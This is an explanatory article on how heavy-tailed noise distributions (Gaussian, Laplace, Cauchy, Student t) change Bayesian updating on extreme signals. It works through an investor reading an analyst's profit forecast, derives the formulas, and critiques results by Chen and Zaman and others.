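# How heavy-tailed signals change Bayesian updating on extreme information

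## Signals, prior beliefs and the weight of tails

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising the probabilities a person assigns to what might be true when she learns something new. Suppose an investor expects a company's profits to stay flat this year and would be mildly surprised if they moved by more than one percentage point either way. An analyst tells her that profits will rise by 10%. The company may be having an extraordinary year, the analyst may have made a bad mistake, or the year may be good and the mistake moderate. The investor has to decide how much of the ten-point gap to attribute to the company's performance and how much to the analyst's error.

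Her decision depends on how often she expects analysts to miss by a very wide margin, which she may never have thought about. She might believe that they are often slightly off and almost never wildly off, or that one occasionally misplaces a decimal point or reads the wrong company's accounts. The two beliefs can be almost identical about everyday errors and still lead her to quite different conclusions about the 10%. Statisticians meet this problem when they deal with outliers, philosophers when they ask how far to trust surprising testimony, and economists when they model how people react to news.

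### Bayes' rule for a continuous quantity

The state, written θ, is the unknown quantity, here the true change in profits. The receiver's prior is her belief about θ before the report, a probability distribution with centre θ0 and width, or scale, σ0. The report is the signal, x. The likelihood is the probability of getting that signal for a given value of θ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood to get the posterior, her distribution after the report.

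Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Continuous Data with Continuous Priors*, illustrate Bayesian updating with three hypotheses that have prior probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and an observation whose probability under each is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability of the observation gives 0.08, 0.15 and 0.18, which add up to 0.41. Dividing each product by 0.41 gives posterior probabilities of about 0.195, 0.366 and 0.439. The first hypothesis nearly doubles in probability because the observation is most probable under it, but it remains the least likely of the three because its prior was so low.

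Profits can change by any amount, so the investor needs probability densities instead of a list, and an integral takes the place of the sum:

f(θ | x) = ℓ(x | θ) f(θ) / ∫ ℓ(x | θ) f(θ) dθ

Here f(θ) is the prior density, ℓ(x | θ) the likelihood and f(θ | x) the posterior density. The integral runs over every possible state, so it has the same value for every θ and only scales the posterior probabilities to add up to one. In Orloff and Bloom's worked example, the prior is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, and the observation is 5, with an error variance of 1. The posterior is also normal, with mean 3.5 and variance 0.5.

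### The signal as truth plus error

To use the rule the receiver needs a likelihood, and the usual way to get one is to treat the signal as the state plus an error:

x = θ + ε

The error ε is the noise. The model takes it to be independent of the state, so the analyst is no more likely to make a large error in a remarkable year than in an ordinary one. This assumption is restrictive, but it makes the likelihood much simpler. If the state is θ, the signal can equal x only if the error equals x − θ, so the likelihood is the noise density at x − θ. In *A Bayesian framework for opinion dynamics models*, Chen and Zaman (2025) recover a range of existing models of opinion change from this set-up, and also allow the source a constant bias. For now the bias is zero.

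In the model, each candidate value of θ divides the gap of 10 points into a surprise about the company and an error by the analyst. If profits are really flat, there is no surprise and the analyst is off by 10 points. If profits are really up 10%, the analyst is exactly right and the surprise is 10 points. If profits are up 5%, the surprise and the error are 5 points each. The prior density measures how plausible the surprise is, the noise density measures how plausible the error is, and the posterior weights each value of θ by the product of the two.

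The noise density describes what the receiver assumes about her source, whose actual record may be better or worse. Two investors with the same prior can read the same report and reach different posteriors without either making a mistake in her reasoning, because they may hold different views of analysts.

### Summarising the result in one number

A posterior is a whole curve, and comparing curves is awkward. The usual summary is the posterior mean, θ1:

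θ1 = ∫ θ ℓ(x − θ) f(θ) dθ / ∫ ℓ(x − θ) f(θ) dθ

The opinion shift is θ1 − θ0, or how far the receiver's best estimate has moved. The signal deviation is the distance between x and θ0, which is 10 for the investor.

The posterior mean is the best estimate if the receiver's loss is the square of her error, which penalizes large errors disproportionately more than small ones. If she estimates θ by a number d, her expected loss is d² − 2d·E[θ] + E[θ²], with the expectations taken over the posterior. The derivative with respect to d is 2d − 2E[θ], which is zero when d equals the posterior mean, and the second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* gives this proof and also covers other losses. If the loss is the absolute size of the error, the best estimate is the posterior median, and if all errors are equally bad, it is the posterior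 mode. The same notes mention a common criticism of squared error, that it penalizes large errors too heavily, which is relevant here because heavy-tailed signals can produce large errors.

The mean can also be a poor summary of the investor's beliefs. Suppose she ends up thinking that profits are equally likely to be close to flat or up by about 10%, and very unlikely to be in between. Her posterior mean is 5%, a figure she considers very unlikely. The opinion shift also doesn't measure changes in confidence. If the analyst had reported exactly 0%, she would have become more confident in her estimate of 0%, but the opinion shift would have been zero.

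### Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy errors

Three noise distributions are enough to work out most of the theory. Each is symmetric about zero, with a single peak there and a scale σε that sets its width.

- **Gaussian:** ℓ(ε) = exp(−ε² / (2σε²)) / (σε√(2π))
- **Laplace:** ℓ(ε) = exp(−|ε| / σε) / (2σε)
- **Cauchy:** ℓ(ε) = 1 / (πσε[1 + (ε/σε)²])

The Gaussian is the bell curve. The Laplace has a sharp point at the centre and falls exponentially on both sides. The Cauchy looks much like a bell curve near the middle, but its tails fall only as the inverse square of the error. The table gives the probability that an error in either direction exceeds a given number of scale units.

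| Noise | More than 1 unit | More than 5 units | More than 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.32 | 0.0000006 | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ |
| Laplace | 0.37 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Cauchy | 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.063 |

The distributions give similar probabilities in the first column, so an investor who had seen only a few of the analyst's ordinary errors would struggle to tell which one applied. At five units the probabilities differ widely. If the analyst's errors have a scale of one point, attributing half of the 10% to the company and half to the analyst's error implies an error of five units. A larger error occurs about once in 1.7 million reports under Gaussian noise, once in 148 under Laplace noise and once in eight under Cauchy noise. Going from five units to ten halves the Cauchy probability but reduces the Gaussian probability by a factor of nearly 40,000 trillion.

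The comparison is not perfectly fair, because a scale of 1 means something different in each row. The Gaussian's scale is its standard deviation. The Laplace has a variance of 2σε², according to Distribution Explorer's *Double Exponential (Laplace) distribution*, so at equal scales its standard deviation is about 1.4 times as large. Even a Laplace distribution narrowed to a standard deviation of 1 puts a probability of about 0.00085 on errors beyond 5, roughly 1,500 times the Gaussian figure.

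No such correction is possible for the Cauchy, which has neither a variance nor a mean. To find a mean, one multiplies each possible error by its density and integrates. For large errors the Cauchy density shrinks like 1/ε², so the product shrinks like 1/ε, whose integral grows without limit. The positive half of the integral goes to plus infinity and the negative half to minus infinity, so their sum is undefined. Chen and Zaman describe their noise as "zero-mean", but for the Cauchy this can only mean that its median and peak are at zero. NIST's *Cauchy Distribution*, an entry in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, notes that 1,000 observations estimate the mean no more accurately than one does.

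One can still compare a Cauchy with a Gaussian by matching the ranges that contain the middle half of their errors. For the Cauchy, that range extends one scale unit either side of zero, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 1.48 matches it. This wider Gaussian gives errors beyond 5 a probability of about 0.0007, compared with 0.126 for the Cauchy. Most of the difference comes from the shape of the tails and would remain under any sensible way of matching the widths.

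Although Cauchy noise has no mean, a receiver with a Gaussian prior who assumes such noise still has a finite posterior mean, because the prior makes very large values of θ improbable and the Cauchy likelihood is bounded. If the prior is also Cauchy, it has no mean, so the opinion shift is measured from the prior's centre instead.

### What makes a tail heavy

A tail is the part of a distribution far from its centre, and tail weight describes how slowly the density falls there. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, note that people from different fields will give different answers when asked what a heavy tail is heavier than. They compare tails with the exponential distribution. A distribution has a heavy right tail if, for every positive μ, the probability of exceeding x, divided by e^(−μx), reaches arbitrarily large values as x increases. Such a tail cannot be bounded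 by a multiple of any exponential, even one that decays very slowly. For the left tail, one reverses the sign of the variable and applies the same test.

The Cauchy distribution meets the definition of heavy-tailed, while the Gaussian falls well short and the Laplace narrowly misses. The Laplace's probability of exceeding x is ½e^(−x/σε), so as x grows, the ratio of this probability to e^(−μx) increases without bound for any μ above 1/σε but falls to zero for any μ below it. Nair and colleagues class the exponential distribution as light-tailed and place it on the boundary. The Laplace belongs there too, because it is exponential on each side of zero.

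Their equivalent condition is easier to picture. When the logarithm of the probability of exceeding x is plotted against x, the Gaussian curve falls ever more steeply, the Laplace curve is a straight line, and the Cauchy curve keeps getting flatter.

The Cauchy also belongs to a narrower class, the distributions with power-law tails, for which the probability of exceeding x eventually falls in proportion to x^(−α). The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, which Vilfredo Pareto introduced to describe wealth. In a power-law tail, doubling the size of an error divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, however large the error already is. The Cauchy has α = 1, so its entry in the table halves between five units and ten. Some heavy-tailed distributions are not power laws, such as the lognormal, whose tail eventually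 falls more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power of x.

### The Student t family

The Gaussian and the Cauchy lie very far apart, and a receiver may well want something in between. The Student t distribution supplies it through a single number ν, its degrees of freedom. With a scale of 1 its density is proportional to

(1 + ε²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

The t distribution is the Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches the Gaussian as ν grows. For any finite ν, its tail is a power law with index ν. According to Lancaster University's *The t Distribution*, the mean exists only when ν is above 1, and the variance, ν/(ν − 2), only when ν is above 2. The probability of an error beyond five scale units falls from 0.126 at ν = 1 to 0.038 at ν = 2, 0.015 at ν = 3 and about 0.0005 at ν = 10.

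That last figure is smaller than the Laplace's 0.0067, although the t distribution with ν = 10 is heavy-tailed and the Laplace is not. The definition concerns behavior in the limit, and the t distribution's tail probability overtakes the Laplace's only at about 20 scale units, where both are around two in a billion. A receiver whose signals never reach that range could safely treat the Laplace as the heavier-tailed of the two.

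Dividing a Gaussian variable by the square root of an independent random quantity (a chi-squared variable over its degrees of freedom) produces a t variable. A receiver should therefore expect t-distributed noise from a source whose errors are Gaussian but whose precision varies from one report to the next in a way she cannot see. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti connected doubt about the precision of observations with the treatment of outliers as early as 1961.

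Suppose the investor's prior and her assumption about the analyst's errors stay fixed while the analyst's report rises from 10% to 100%, to 1,000% and on without limit. The shift in her opinion could keep growing with the report, level off at a ceiling, or shrink back towards zero, as though she had never seen the report. Which of these happens depends on the properties of two distributions, her prior and the one she assumes for the analyst's errors.

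## How the slope of the log-likelihood sets the size of the shift

Chen and Zaman came to this question from opinion dynamics, the study of how people's opinions change as they hear from one another. In the field's best-known model, Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person adopts a weighted average of her own opinion and other people's, so her opinion moves a fixed fraction of the way toward theirs. In the later bounded-confidence models, people average only with those whose views are within some threshold of their own. Modellers chose these responses to match behavior that psychologists had observed. Chen and Zaman instead derive the response from Bayes' rule, and get different models by changing only the prior and the noise distribution.

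With a Gaussian prior, Gaussian noise produces DeGroot's linear updating. Laplace noise produces a shift that levels off as the signal grows, which the paper presents as a new model. Cauchy noise produces a shift that gradually fades toward zero for extreme signals. The paper identifies this with bounded confidence, although the original bounded-confidence models have a sharp cut-off. All three results depend on one property of the noise distribution, its score.

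### What the score measures

Any factor that multiplies the likelihood of every state equally cancels out of Bayes' rule. A report can be fantastically improbable and still leave the receiver's opinion where it was, provided that it is about equally improbable under every state she takes seriously. Her opinion moves only if the report is more probable under some of those states than under others. The score measures this difference locally, as the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the state:

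s(θ) = d/dθ log ℓ(x − θ)

If the score is 0.2, raising θ by a small amount h multiplies the likelihood of the report by about 1 + 0.2h. Let d = x − θ0 now be the signed signal deviation. The table gives the score at the prior mean for each noise distribution. It also shows, for σε = 1, how many times more probable a report becomes when the error needed to explain it shrinks by one unit.

| Noise | Score at θ0 | Error of 9 instead of 10 | Error of 99 instead of 100 |
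|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | d/σε² | 13,400 | 1.6 × 10⁴³ |
| Laplace | sign(d)/σε | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Cauchy | 2d/(d² + σε²) | 1.23 | 1.02 |

Under Gaussian noise, the 10% report the investor heard is 13,400 times more probable if profits are up 1% than if they are flat. Each additional unit of distance between the report and actual profit growth changes the likelihood by a larger factor than the one before. Under Laplace noise, the factor is constant. Under Cauchy noise, it approaches one as the distance grows, because a miss of 100 points is almost as likely as a miss of 99. The Cauchy score peaks at 1/σε when d equals σε, then falls roughly as 2/d.

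### Prior variance times score

To turn the score into a shift, Chen and Zaman use a uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly between θ0 − δ and θ0 + δ and rules out everything else. Let u = θ − θ0. If the range is narrow, the likelihood is nearly a straight line across it:

ℓ(x − θ0 − u) ≈ L + L′u

Here L is the likelihood at θ0 and L′ is its slope with respect to θ. The shift is the average of u, with each value weighted by this likelihood. Under the prior, u averages zero and u² averages δ²/3, so the numerator of the weighted average is L′δ²/3 and the denominator is L. Since L′/L is the score,

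θ1 − θ0 ≈ (δ²/3) × s(θ0)

The factor δ²/3 is the variance of the uniform prior. Repeating the calculation with another narrow, symmetric prior gives that prior's variance instead, so the shift is approximately the prior variance times the score. A receiver's belief shifts more when she was less sure to begin with, and when the signal discriminates more sharply between the states she thought plausible.

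The rule can be used to check more elaborate results. With a Laplace prior of scale σ0 and Cauchy noise, the prior variance is 2σ0² and the score tends to 2/d for distant signals, so the shift should be 4σ0²/d. Expanding the Cauchy likelihood in powers of u/d confirms this. Chen and Zaman instead give 2σ0²/d, the same as for a Gaussian prior, although their formulas for small signals with very wide noise correctly differ by a factor of two between the priors.

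### Where the rule breaks down

Suppose the investor is certain that profits will change by at most one point in either direction and thinks every change in that range is equally likely. Then δ = 1 and her prior variance is 1/3. The analyst again reports 10%, with σε = 1. For Cauchy noise, the rule gives a shift of 0.066, which matches the exact value to three decimal places. For Laplace noise, it gives 0.333, slightly above the exact 0.313. For Gaussian noise, it gives 3.33, which is impossible because she has ruled out any change above 1, and the exact shift is 0.89.

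The Gaussian score here is 10, which makes the likelihood hundreds of millions of times higher at the top of her range than at the bottom. No straight line can approximate that. It is much better to treat the logarithm of the likelihood as a straight line with slope s. The posterior is then a uniform distribution tilted by an exponential, with density proportional to e^(su) between −δ and δ. The integral of e^(su) over that range is 2 sinh(sδ)/s, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to s is the mean of u:

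θ1 − θ0 ≈ δ coth(sδ) − 1/s

For small sδ, this is sδ²/3 − s³δ⁴/45 + …, whose leading term, sδ²/3, is Chen and Zaman's rule. For large sδ, it is close to δ − 1/s, which approaches δ but never exceeds it.

| s × δ | Shift by the rule, in units of δ | Tilted-uniform mean, in units of δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 3.333 | 0.900 |

The rule is accurate when δ times the score is small. Under Laplace noise, this product depends only on the ratio of δ to σε, however extreme the report. The tilted-uniform formula is exact once the report lies outside the prior's range. Under Cauchy noise, the score falls with distance, so the rule becomes more accurate as the report becomes more extreme. Under Gaussian noise, the score grows without limit, so the rule fails for a large enough report, however narrow the prior.

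With δ fixed, the shift is roughly linear only while d is well below σε²/δ. For larger d it flattens out at δ, a limit set by the prior rather than the noise. This conflicts with Chen and Zaman, who offer the rule as a guide to large signals and conclude from it that Gaussian noise with a bounded prior gives linear updating. Linear updating at every distance requires a prior that leaves distant states possible, such as a Gaussian.

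### An exact version for Gaussian priors

A Gaussian prior also allows an exact result. Let m(x) be the predictive density, the density that the receiver assigned to the signal before it arrived. It is the denominator in Bayes' rule:

m(x) = ∫ ℓ(x − θ) f(θ) dθ = ∫ f(x − ε) ℓ(ε) dε

In the second form x appears only inside the prior density, so differentiating m means differentiating f. For a Gaussian, f′(θ) = −(θ − θ0) f(θ)/σ0², and therefore

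m′(x) = −(1/σ0²) ∫ (θ − θ0) ℓ(x − θ) f(θ) dθ

Dividing the integral by m(x) gives the posterior average of θ − θ0, which is the opinion shift. Hence

θ1 − θ0 = −σ0² × d/dx log m(x)

The only assumption about the noise is that it is independent of the state. *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (Datta and Polson, 2025) traces the result to a 1991 paper by Polson. Under this result, the investor's response depends on how quickly reports become less likely, in her view, as they become more extreme. A report of 10% moves her a long way if she considers 11% much less likely than 10%, but hardly at all if she considers the two about equally unlikely.

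Differentiating the first form of m instead puts the derivative on the likelihood, and gives the same shift in terms of the score:

θ1 − θ0 = σ0² × E[s(θ) | x]

Hansen and Tong (2026) derive this identity in *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* to study forecasting models that revise a parameter in proportion to the score. The exact shift uses the average score over all the states the receiver considers possible after the signal, while the simpler rule uses only the score at the prior mean.

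For Gaussian noise the score at θ is (x − θ)/σε², and its posterior average is (x − θ1)/σε². Putting this into the identity and solving for θ1 gives the standard linear result:

θ1 − θ0 = σ0²/(σ0² + σε²) × d

The rule would give σ0²d/σε², because it ignores that the signal's pull weakens as the opinion moves towards it. This overstates the shift by a factor of 1 + σ0²/σε² at every distance. Hansen and Tong point out that when the prior is wider than the noise, the rule moves the opinion past the signal. The rule therefore also requires the prior to be narrow relative to the noise, which is separate from the requirement on the size of δ times the score.

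The other two cases also follow from the identity. A Laplace score is always 1/σε or −1/σε, so its average cannot exceed 1/σε and the shift cannot exceed σ0²/σε, whatever the report. A Cauchy score tends to zero with distance, so the shift does too.

Hansen and Tong prove that for smooth likelihoods the rule's error shrinks with the square of the prior variance. They also measured the error in 100,000 simulated pairs of state and signal, with noise from a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and unit variance. With a prior variance of 0.01, the root-mean-square error was 0.00016. At 0.04 it was 0.0024, about fifteen times as large, and at 0.32 it was 0.11, roughly a fifth of the prior's standard deviation. Evaluating the score at the updated estimate instead of the prior mean reduced the error at 0.32 to 0.028. That version requires solving an equation, since the estimate appears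 on both sides, and the solution is the posterior mode.

### Tweedie's formula

A better-known result has the same structure but assumes that the noise is Gaussian and lets the prior take any form:

θ1 = x + σε² × d/dx log m(x)

This is Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins reported in 1956 and credited to the statistician M. C. K. Tweedie. Datta and Polson relay a suggestion that it should be named after Eddington. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines its use on large collections of estimates, where the highest few probably overstate the true values. A statistician with thousands of estimates can work out m from them and correct each one without specifying a prior. The investor has only one report, so she has to derive m from her own assumptions.

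Chen and Zaman remark that their rule resembles Tweedie's formula, but they describe the formula as assuming a Gaussian prior, when it actually assumes a Gaussian error. The difference matters a great deal for extreme signals. If either the surprise, θ − θ0, or the error, ε, is Gaussian, its expected value given the signal is minus its variance times the slope of log m, whatever the distribution of the other. If the other has a power-law tail, log m is nearly flat at extreme signals, so the expected value of the Gaussian part is close to zero and the heavy-tailed part accounts for almost the whole gap between the signal and θ0.

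If the prior is Gaussian and the noise is Cauchy, the investor concludes that the analyst has made a mistake, and her opinion returns to θ0. If instead the prior is heavy-tailed and the noise is Gaussian, she concludes that the company has had an extraordinary year, and her opinion moves to the reported value. Kulkarni, DasGupta and Vidakovic (2026) prove this result for a broad class of priors with power-law tails in *Horseshoe-Type Shrinkage from Ratio-Generated Priors*. The slope of log m is equally flat in both cases, which differ only in whether she assumes the prior or the noise is Gaussian.

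### Why small signals give linear updating

If the prior and the noise are both symmetric, a signal exactly at θ0 produces no shift, and equal deviations in opposite directions produce equal and opposite shifts. A smooth curve through the origin looks like a straight line if one examines a short enough piece of it. For small d, therefore,

θ1 − θ0 ≈ ωd

under every noise distribution considered here, with a slope ω that depends on the prior and the noise. This is DeGroot's rule. For a Gaussian prior and noise of the same scale, Chen and Zaman's formulas put ω at 0.50 for Gaussian noise, 0.53 for Laplace and 0.47 for Cauchy. Watching how someone responds to unremarkable news would reveal almost nothing about how she would respond to an astonishing report.

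With Laplace noise, averaging removes a jump in the score, which goes from −1/σε to 1/σε as the signal passes the prior mean. Without averaging, the rule would have the investor make her full shift in response to a report of 0.001%. The averaged score equals the posterior probability that θ is below x minus the posterior probability that θ is above x, all divided by σε. It is zero when x = θ0 and changes gradually as x moves through the range of states she considers plausible.

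DeGroot's weight also stays the same however many times people talk, whereas a Bayesian's usually falls. If her posterior becomes her next prior, the prior variance shrinks with each report. When her initial prior and the noise are Gaussian with the same standard deviation, the successive weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Chen and Zaman recover a constant weight by letting the state drift between reports, which adds uncertainty back each time. If each period's drift has the same standard deviation as the noise, the weight settles at about 0.62. This calculation is the Kalman filter, the standard engineering method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements.

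Chen and Zaman also assert, without giving a proof, that ω must be less than one whenever the prior and the noise are proper and symmetric. There is a simple counterexample. Suppose a pending court ruling will either raise profits by one point or lower them by one, and the investor considers the outcomes equally likely. A report x arrives with Gaussian noise of variance v. The odds in favor of +1 are then e^(2x/v), and her posterior mean is

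θ1 = tanh(x/v)

whose slope at zero is 1/v. With v = 0.25 the slope is 4, and a report of just 0.1 moves her estimate to 0.38. Nothing has gone wrong with her reasoning. She knows that the truth is not 0.1, and the report is modest evidence for the higher of the only two possibilities. Replacing the two points with two narrow humps, to give the prior a density, would barely change the slope.

The claim does hold if the prior has a single peak. Integrating by parts gives the slope for symmetric distributions as

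ω = 1 + ∫ (θ − θ0) f′(θ) ℓ(θ0 − θ) dθ / m(θ0)

When the prior density rises to a peak at θ0 and falls afterwards, f′(θ) and θ − θ0 have opposite signs everywhere, so the integral is negative and ω is below one. For a Gaussian prior, Hansen and Tong (2026) show in *Exact Likelihood Inference and Robust Filtering for Gauss-Cauchy Convolution Models* that the posterior variance equals σ0² times one minus the slope. Since a variance is positive, the slope is below one whatever the size of the signal or the shape of the noise distribution.

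With other single-peaked priors, the slope of the receiver's estimate can exceed one away from the center. If the noise is Gaussian, the slope exceeds one wherever log m is convex, or curves upward (Cunningham 2026, *Too Much Good News is Bad News*). In the court case with v below one, reports cluster around −1 and +1 with a dip between them, so log m is convex at the prior mean. With a Cauchy prior, log m is convex in the tails, where each extra point in the report moves the receiver's estimate by more than a point, bringing the estimate closer to the signal.

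## Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy signals compared

With a Gaussian prior, a one-point increase in the analyst's report never raises the investor's estimate by more than one point, whatever she assumes about the analyst's errors. Her assumption still greatly affects how far her estimate moves. Suppose her prior is centred at 0% with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the analyst's errors have a scale of one point. Because her prior mean is zero, the shift equals her new estimate, which the table gives in percentage points.

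| Report | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A report of 1% has nearly the same effect in all three columns. A report of 10% moves her 25 times as far under Gaussian noise as under Cauchy noise. The Cauchy shift peaks at about 0.75, for a report near 2.5%, and at 10% it is smaller than at 1%.

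### Gaussian noise

Multiplying the prior by the likelihood adds their exponents, so the posterior density is proportional to

exp[−(θ − θ0)²/(2σ0²) − (x − θ)²/(2σε²)]

The exponent is quadratic in θ, which makes the posterior Gaussian. The coefficient of θ² is −½(1/σ0² + 1/σε²) and the coefficient of θ is θ0/σ0² + x/σε². In a Gaussian with mean θ1 and variance v, these coefficients are −1/(2v) and θ1/v. Matching them gives

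1/v = 1/σ0² + 1/σε²

θ1 = v(θ0/σ0² + x/σε²)

The inverse of a variance is a precision. The posterior mean is therefore an average of the prior mean and the report, weighted by their precisions, and the posterior precision is the sum of the two. Subtracting θ0 gives the same linear shift as the score identity did:

θ1 − θ0 = σ0²/(σ0² + σε²) × d

The formula for v does not include the report, x, so the investor is exactly as confident after a report of 10% as after a report of 0%. After the 10% report, her posterior has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 0.71 points, so she is 95% sure that profits rose by between 3.6% and 6.4%. Before the report, she gave growth above 3.6% a probability of about 1 in 6,600, and she gave the same probability to an analyst overstating growth by more than 3.6 points. She is now 95% sure that both happened. This follows from her assumptions, because under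 Gaussian tails a 10-point error alone is far less likely than a 5-point surprise in growth combined with a 5-point error.

### Laplace noise

For any state below the report, the Laplace log-likelihood is −(x − θ)/σε plus a constant, so it rises in a straight line with θ. Adding a straight line to a quadratic moves the quadratic's peak without changing its width. With both scales equal to one and θ0 = 0,

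−θ²/2 + θ = −(θ − 1)²/2 + ½

For values of θ below the report, the posterior is a piece of a Gaussian centred at 1 with the prior's variance. Above the report, the log-likelihood slopes the other way, so the piece has the same variance but is centred at −1. For general scales, the two centres are θ0 + σ0²/σε and θ0 − σ0²/σε.

Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The areas of the two pieces are proportional to

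A = e^(−d/σε) × Φ(d/σ0 − σ0/σε)

B = e^(d/σε) × Φ(−d/σ0 − σ0/σε)

The posterior probability that the state lies below the report is A/(A + B). Putting this into the average Laplace score and multiplying by σ0² gives

θ1 − θ0 = (σ0²/σε) × (A − B)/(A + B)

This is the closed form that Chen and Zaman give, rewritten in terms of Φ. For a report of 2%, the calculation runs as follows:

A = e^(−2) × Φ(1) = 0.1353 × 0.8413 = 0.1139

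B = e^2 × Φ(−3) = 7.389 × 0.00135 = 0.0100

θ1 − θ0 = (0.1139 − 0.0100)/(0.1139 + 0.0100) = 0.84

The investor is now 92% sure that the analyst's figure is too high. At a report of 5%, A is about 46,000 times B, so the ratio (A − B)/(A + B) is almost exactly one and the shift has almost reached its maximum of σ0²/σε.

The report is now too far out to cut off any noticeable part of the lower Gaussian, so the posterior has the same shape and width as the prior but is centered one point higher. A report of 5,000% would produce the same posterior as a report of 5%.

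Kulkarni and colleagues find the same constant when the roles are reversed, with a Laplace prior and Gaussian noise. The estimate then falls short of a very large observation by the noise variance divided by the prior's scale. In *Posterior moments and quantiles for the normal location model with Laplace prior*, De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi (2019) derive the full posterior distribution for this case. Their unknown quantity corresponds to the analyst's error in the investor's problem, so their formulas also describe the investor's posterior. That posterior is most skewed at a report of 1.32%, with a skewness of −0.41 and the longer tail on the low side.

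Because her posterior is lopsided, its mean, median and mode differ. After a report of 1%, the mean is 0.50%, the median is 0.57% by the quantile formula of De Luca and colleagues, and the mode is 1.00%. The Laplace density has a sharp point at zero error, so the mode equals the report up to σ0²/σε and stays at that value for larger reports. An investor who gave only her most probable value would seem to accept reports up to 1% in full and ignore any excess.

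Chen and Zaman also approximate the response with a simpler curve, which rises at the small-signal slope until it reaches the limit and then stays flat. In the example, the corner is at a report of 1.9%, where the simplified curve gives a shift of 1.00 and the exact shift is 0.81. The approximation works well for very small and very large reports, but it doesn't show how gradually the response levels off.

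### Cauchy noise

The Cauchy case has no such simple split. The easiest route is through the predictive density m(x). The report is the sum of a Gaussian state and a Cauchy error. Cook (2010), in *Asymptotic results for Normal-Cauchy model*, finds the density of such a sum with Fourier transforms, which turn the convolution of two densities into a product. The result involves the scaled complementary error function,

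erfcx(z) = e^(z²) × (1 − (2/√π) ∫ e^(−t²) dt), with the integral running from 0 to z

evaluated at a complex number:

z = (σε + i·d)/(√2·σ0)

m(x) = Re[erfcx(z)] / (σ0√(2π))

Re and Im stand for the real and imaginary parts. The shift under a Gaussian prior is −σ0² times the slope of log m. Using the fact that the derivative of erfcx(z) is 2z·erfcx(z) − 2/√π, one arrives at the formula in Chen and Zaman:

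θ1 = x + σε × Im[erfcx(z)] / Re[erfcx(z)]

At a report of 2%, erfcx(z) is 0.2274 − 0.2916i. The ratio of its imaginary part to its real part is −1.28, so the estimate is 2 − 1.28 = 0.72.

The behavior at large distances is hard to see in this formula but easy to see in m. An enormous report almost certainly contains an enormous error, since the Gaussian prior makes an enormous state so improbable. Far from θ0, m therefore falls in the same way as the Cauchy density, in proportion to 1/d². Its logarithm is a constant minus 2 log d, whose slope is −2/d, so

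θ1 − θ0 ≈ 2σ0²/d

In the example, this approximation gives 0.200 for a report of 10%, while the exact value is 0.204. Keeping one more term in the expansion of m multiplies the approximation by 1 + (3σ0² − σε²)/d², which accounts for the difference. Chen and Zaman use a finer approximation in deriving the same limit, but it divides by this factor instead of multiplying by it and gives 0.196. Cook proves that in the reversed problem, with a Cauchy prior and Gaussian noise, the distance between the estimate and the observation y is of order 1/y. His more detailed formula puts the estimate on the wrong side of a large observation because it keeps two terms in the numerator and only one in the denominator. With two terms in both, the estimate falls short of the observation by about twice the noise variance divided by y, which matches the limit here.

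### The effect of the analyst's accuracy

The Cauchy limit does not depend on σε. If the investor thought the analyst ten times as accurate, with errors on a scale of 0.1 points instead of one, a sufficiently distant report would still move her by about 2/d. A narrower Cauchy distribution makes huge errors less likely, but it reduces the probability of a 99-point error by the same factor as that of a 100-point error. Under Laplace noise, the same change would raise the limit from one point to ten.

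Accuracy matters under all three distributions when reports are close to the prior mean. The table shows the fraction of a very small report that the investor accepts, calculated from the closed forms with her prior's standard deviation still at one.

| Scale of the analyst's errors | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
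| 10 | 0.010 | 0.076 | 0.019 |

In the bottom row, an investor who assumes Laplace errors responds to small reports from a very poor source almost eight times as strongly as one who assumes Gaussian errors, because the Laplace density has a sharp point at its center. For wide noise, Chen and Zaman show that the Laplace fraction is close to 0.80σ0/σε, whereas the Cauchy fraction is close to 2σ0²/σε² and the Gaussian one to σ0²/σε². Making the noise ten times wider therefore divides the Laplace fraction by ten and the others by a hundred. The Laplace response is not stronger for large reports, because the Laplace shift in this case is limited to 0.1 points, and the Gaussian shift exceeds that once the report passes about 10%.

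### How confident the receiver ends up

The noise distribution also determines how sure the investor is of her new estimate. Her prior variance was one, and the table gives her posterior variance.

| Report | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise | Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 2% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

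A report that agrees with her prior roughly halves her variance under every assumption. Under Laplace noise, this gain in confidence disappears as the report becomes more extreme. Under Cauchy noise, some extreme reports leave her less certain than if she had never heard from the analyst. Her variance peaks at about 1.16, for a report near 3.7%, then returns towards its prior value of one as she becomes sure that the analyst has made a mistake. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan described this rise and fall in a 1981 note, *A moment of indecision*.

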